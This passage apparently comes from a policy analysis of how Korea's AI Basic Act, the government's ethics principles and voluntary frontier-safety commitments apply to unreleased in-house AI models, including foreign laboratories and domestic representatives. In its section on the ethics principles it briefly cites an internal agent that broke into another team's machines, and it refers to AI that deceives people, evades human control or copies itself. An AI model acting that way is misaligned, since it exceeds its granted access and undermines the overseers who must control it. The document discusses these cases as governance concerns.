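An honest operator will tell the ministry about its model, and may also have to report a serious incident. If the operator stays silent, the ministry's best source is probably an employee. A complaint is enough to open an investigation, and an engineer could describe the model's size and the missing risk assessment. The ministry could also learn from what the company publishes. Developers like to announce large chip purchases, and a research paper about a small model may mention the larger, unreleased one that helped train it. Such evidence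 shows that a model exists but reveals little about its risks.

The ministry could learn a little about unreleased models from industry surveys and its help desk. Article 38 covers surveys and statistics, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's headings, and the ministry could use a survey of the AI industry to ask about large training runs. Companies also reveal something about themselves when they ask the help desk for advice. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online consultations, 212 of them about transparency, according to 전자신문's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Most companies that contact the desk are probably concerned with labels and high-impact AI, not secret frontier models.

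The ministry may not be looking very hard either. Jie reported in January 2026 that the government still believed no model met the criteria for the safety duties. A ministry that believes this has no particular developer to suspect. Kim Sung-won's bill to let the state designate dangerous models would face the same difficulty, because the state cannot designate a model it doesn't know about.

### Foreign laboratories

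A model used only inside a foreign company can affect the Korean market or users in Korea, which is the test in Article 4(1) for conduct abroad. For example, an investment firm in New York might use an in-house model to trade Korean shares, or a retailer in Tokyo might let an internal agent set prices for its Korean customers. Both uses would affect the Korean market much more directly than a research model that writes code in California.

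But such an effect does not make either company an operator. The investment firm sells no AI, so it has no operator's duties, however many Korean shares its model trades. The retailer has none either, because it sells goods, not AI. If either company also provided AI in Korea, the effect on the market would matter, because it would answer the objection that the in-house model has nothing to do with the country.

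Enforcement is even harder abroad because Korean officials cannot simply enter an office in California, where a foreign laboratory may keep all its logs. Article 36 partly addresses this by requiring some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative. According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of the safety measures, asks for confirmations about high-impact AI and supports the operator's safety work on high-impact AI.

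A representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but that person may not know about unreleased models. The only requirement Shin & Kim mention is an address or place of business in Korea, so a local law firm could presumably do the job without knowing anything about the laboratory's research. Future of Privacy Forum reports that foreign companies used to appoint unrelated third parties as their agents under Korean privacy law, a practice one lawmaker criticised as merely formal compliance. A 2025 amendment required companies with a Korean business unit to appoint that unit and supervise it properly. A similar rule in the AI Basic Act would help, although even a Korean subsidiary might not know what its parent is training.

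### Ethics principles and voluntary commitments

The government's AI Ethics Principles of 21 August 2026 (*대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*) apply to unreleased models more clearly than the Act does. The government issued them under Article 27 as voluntary norms with no legal force. They define an AI supplier as anyone involved in planning, developing, providing, operating or managing AI, so a developer counts as a supplier even if it never provides its model to others. An AI user includes an organisation that uses AI in its own work, and one organisation can have several roles. The laboratory in Daejeon, which has no duties under the Act, is both a supplier and a user under the principles.

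Several of the principles apply well to internal agents. Under these principles, suppliers should limit an AI's access rights and be able to detect and respond when it exceeds its purpose or authority. This would cover the agent that broke into another team's machines, even though its escape was probably not a reportable incident under the draft Notice. According to the explanatory notes, which also mention AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself, suppliers should check from the development stage for misuse that could cause large-scale harm. Organisations with greater capabilities and resources should accept greater responsibility.

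The principles have no thresholds, deadlines, penalties or provisions for reporting to the ministry. The government plans to add a checklist for self-assessment, but according to the notes, the explanations should not be treated as new duties. After an accident, a court hearing a negligence claim might still consider the principles when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

Article 30 supports voluntary testing and certification. Under it, operators should try to obtain certification before they provide high-impact AI, which puts little pressure on a developer with no plans to provide anything. The Act also gives a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which assesses AI safety. A laboratory could ask the institute to examine an unreleased model and probably would not become an operator by doing so.

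The most specific promises about unreleased models are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Naver, Samsung Electronics and 14 other companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess risks across the AI life cycle, including before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

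These promises take effect earlier than any duty under the Act, and they apply even if a company has no customers. But no regulator can enforce them, and they cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Korean company whose models are well behind the best American ones could fairly say it has nothing to assess yet.

In its AI Safety Framework, published in June 2024, Naver said it aims to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months for the risk that people lose control of them, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. This timetable does not depend on a launch, so it could cover a model that Naver keeps in-house. To prevent misuse, Naver may restrict a risky system to authorised users or delay its release until more safeguards are ready. Naver's own staff could presumably still use a system whose release was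 delayed. In a 2025 review, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks for frontier AI, including Naver but not Samsung.
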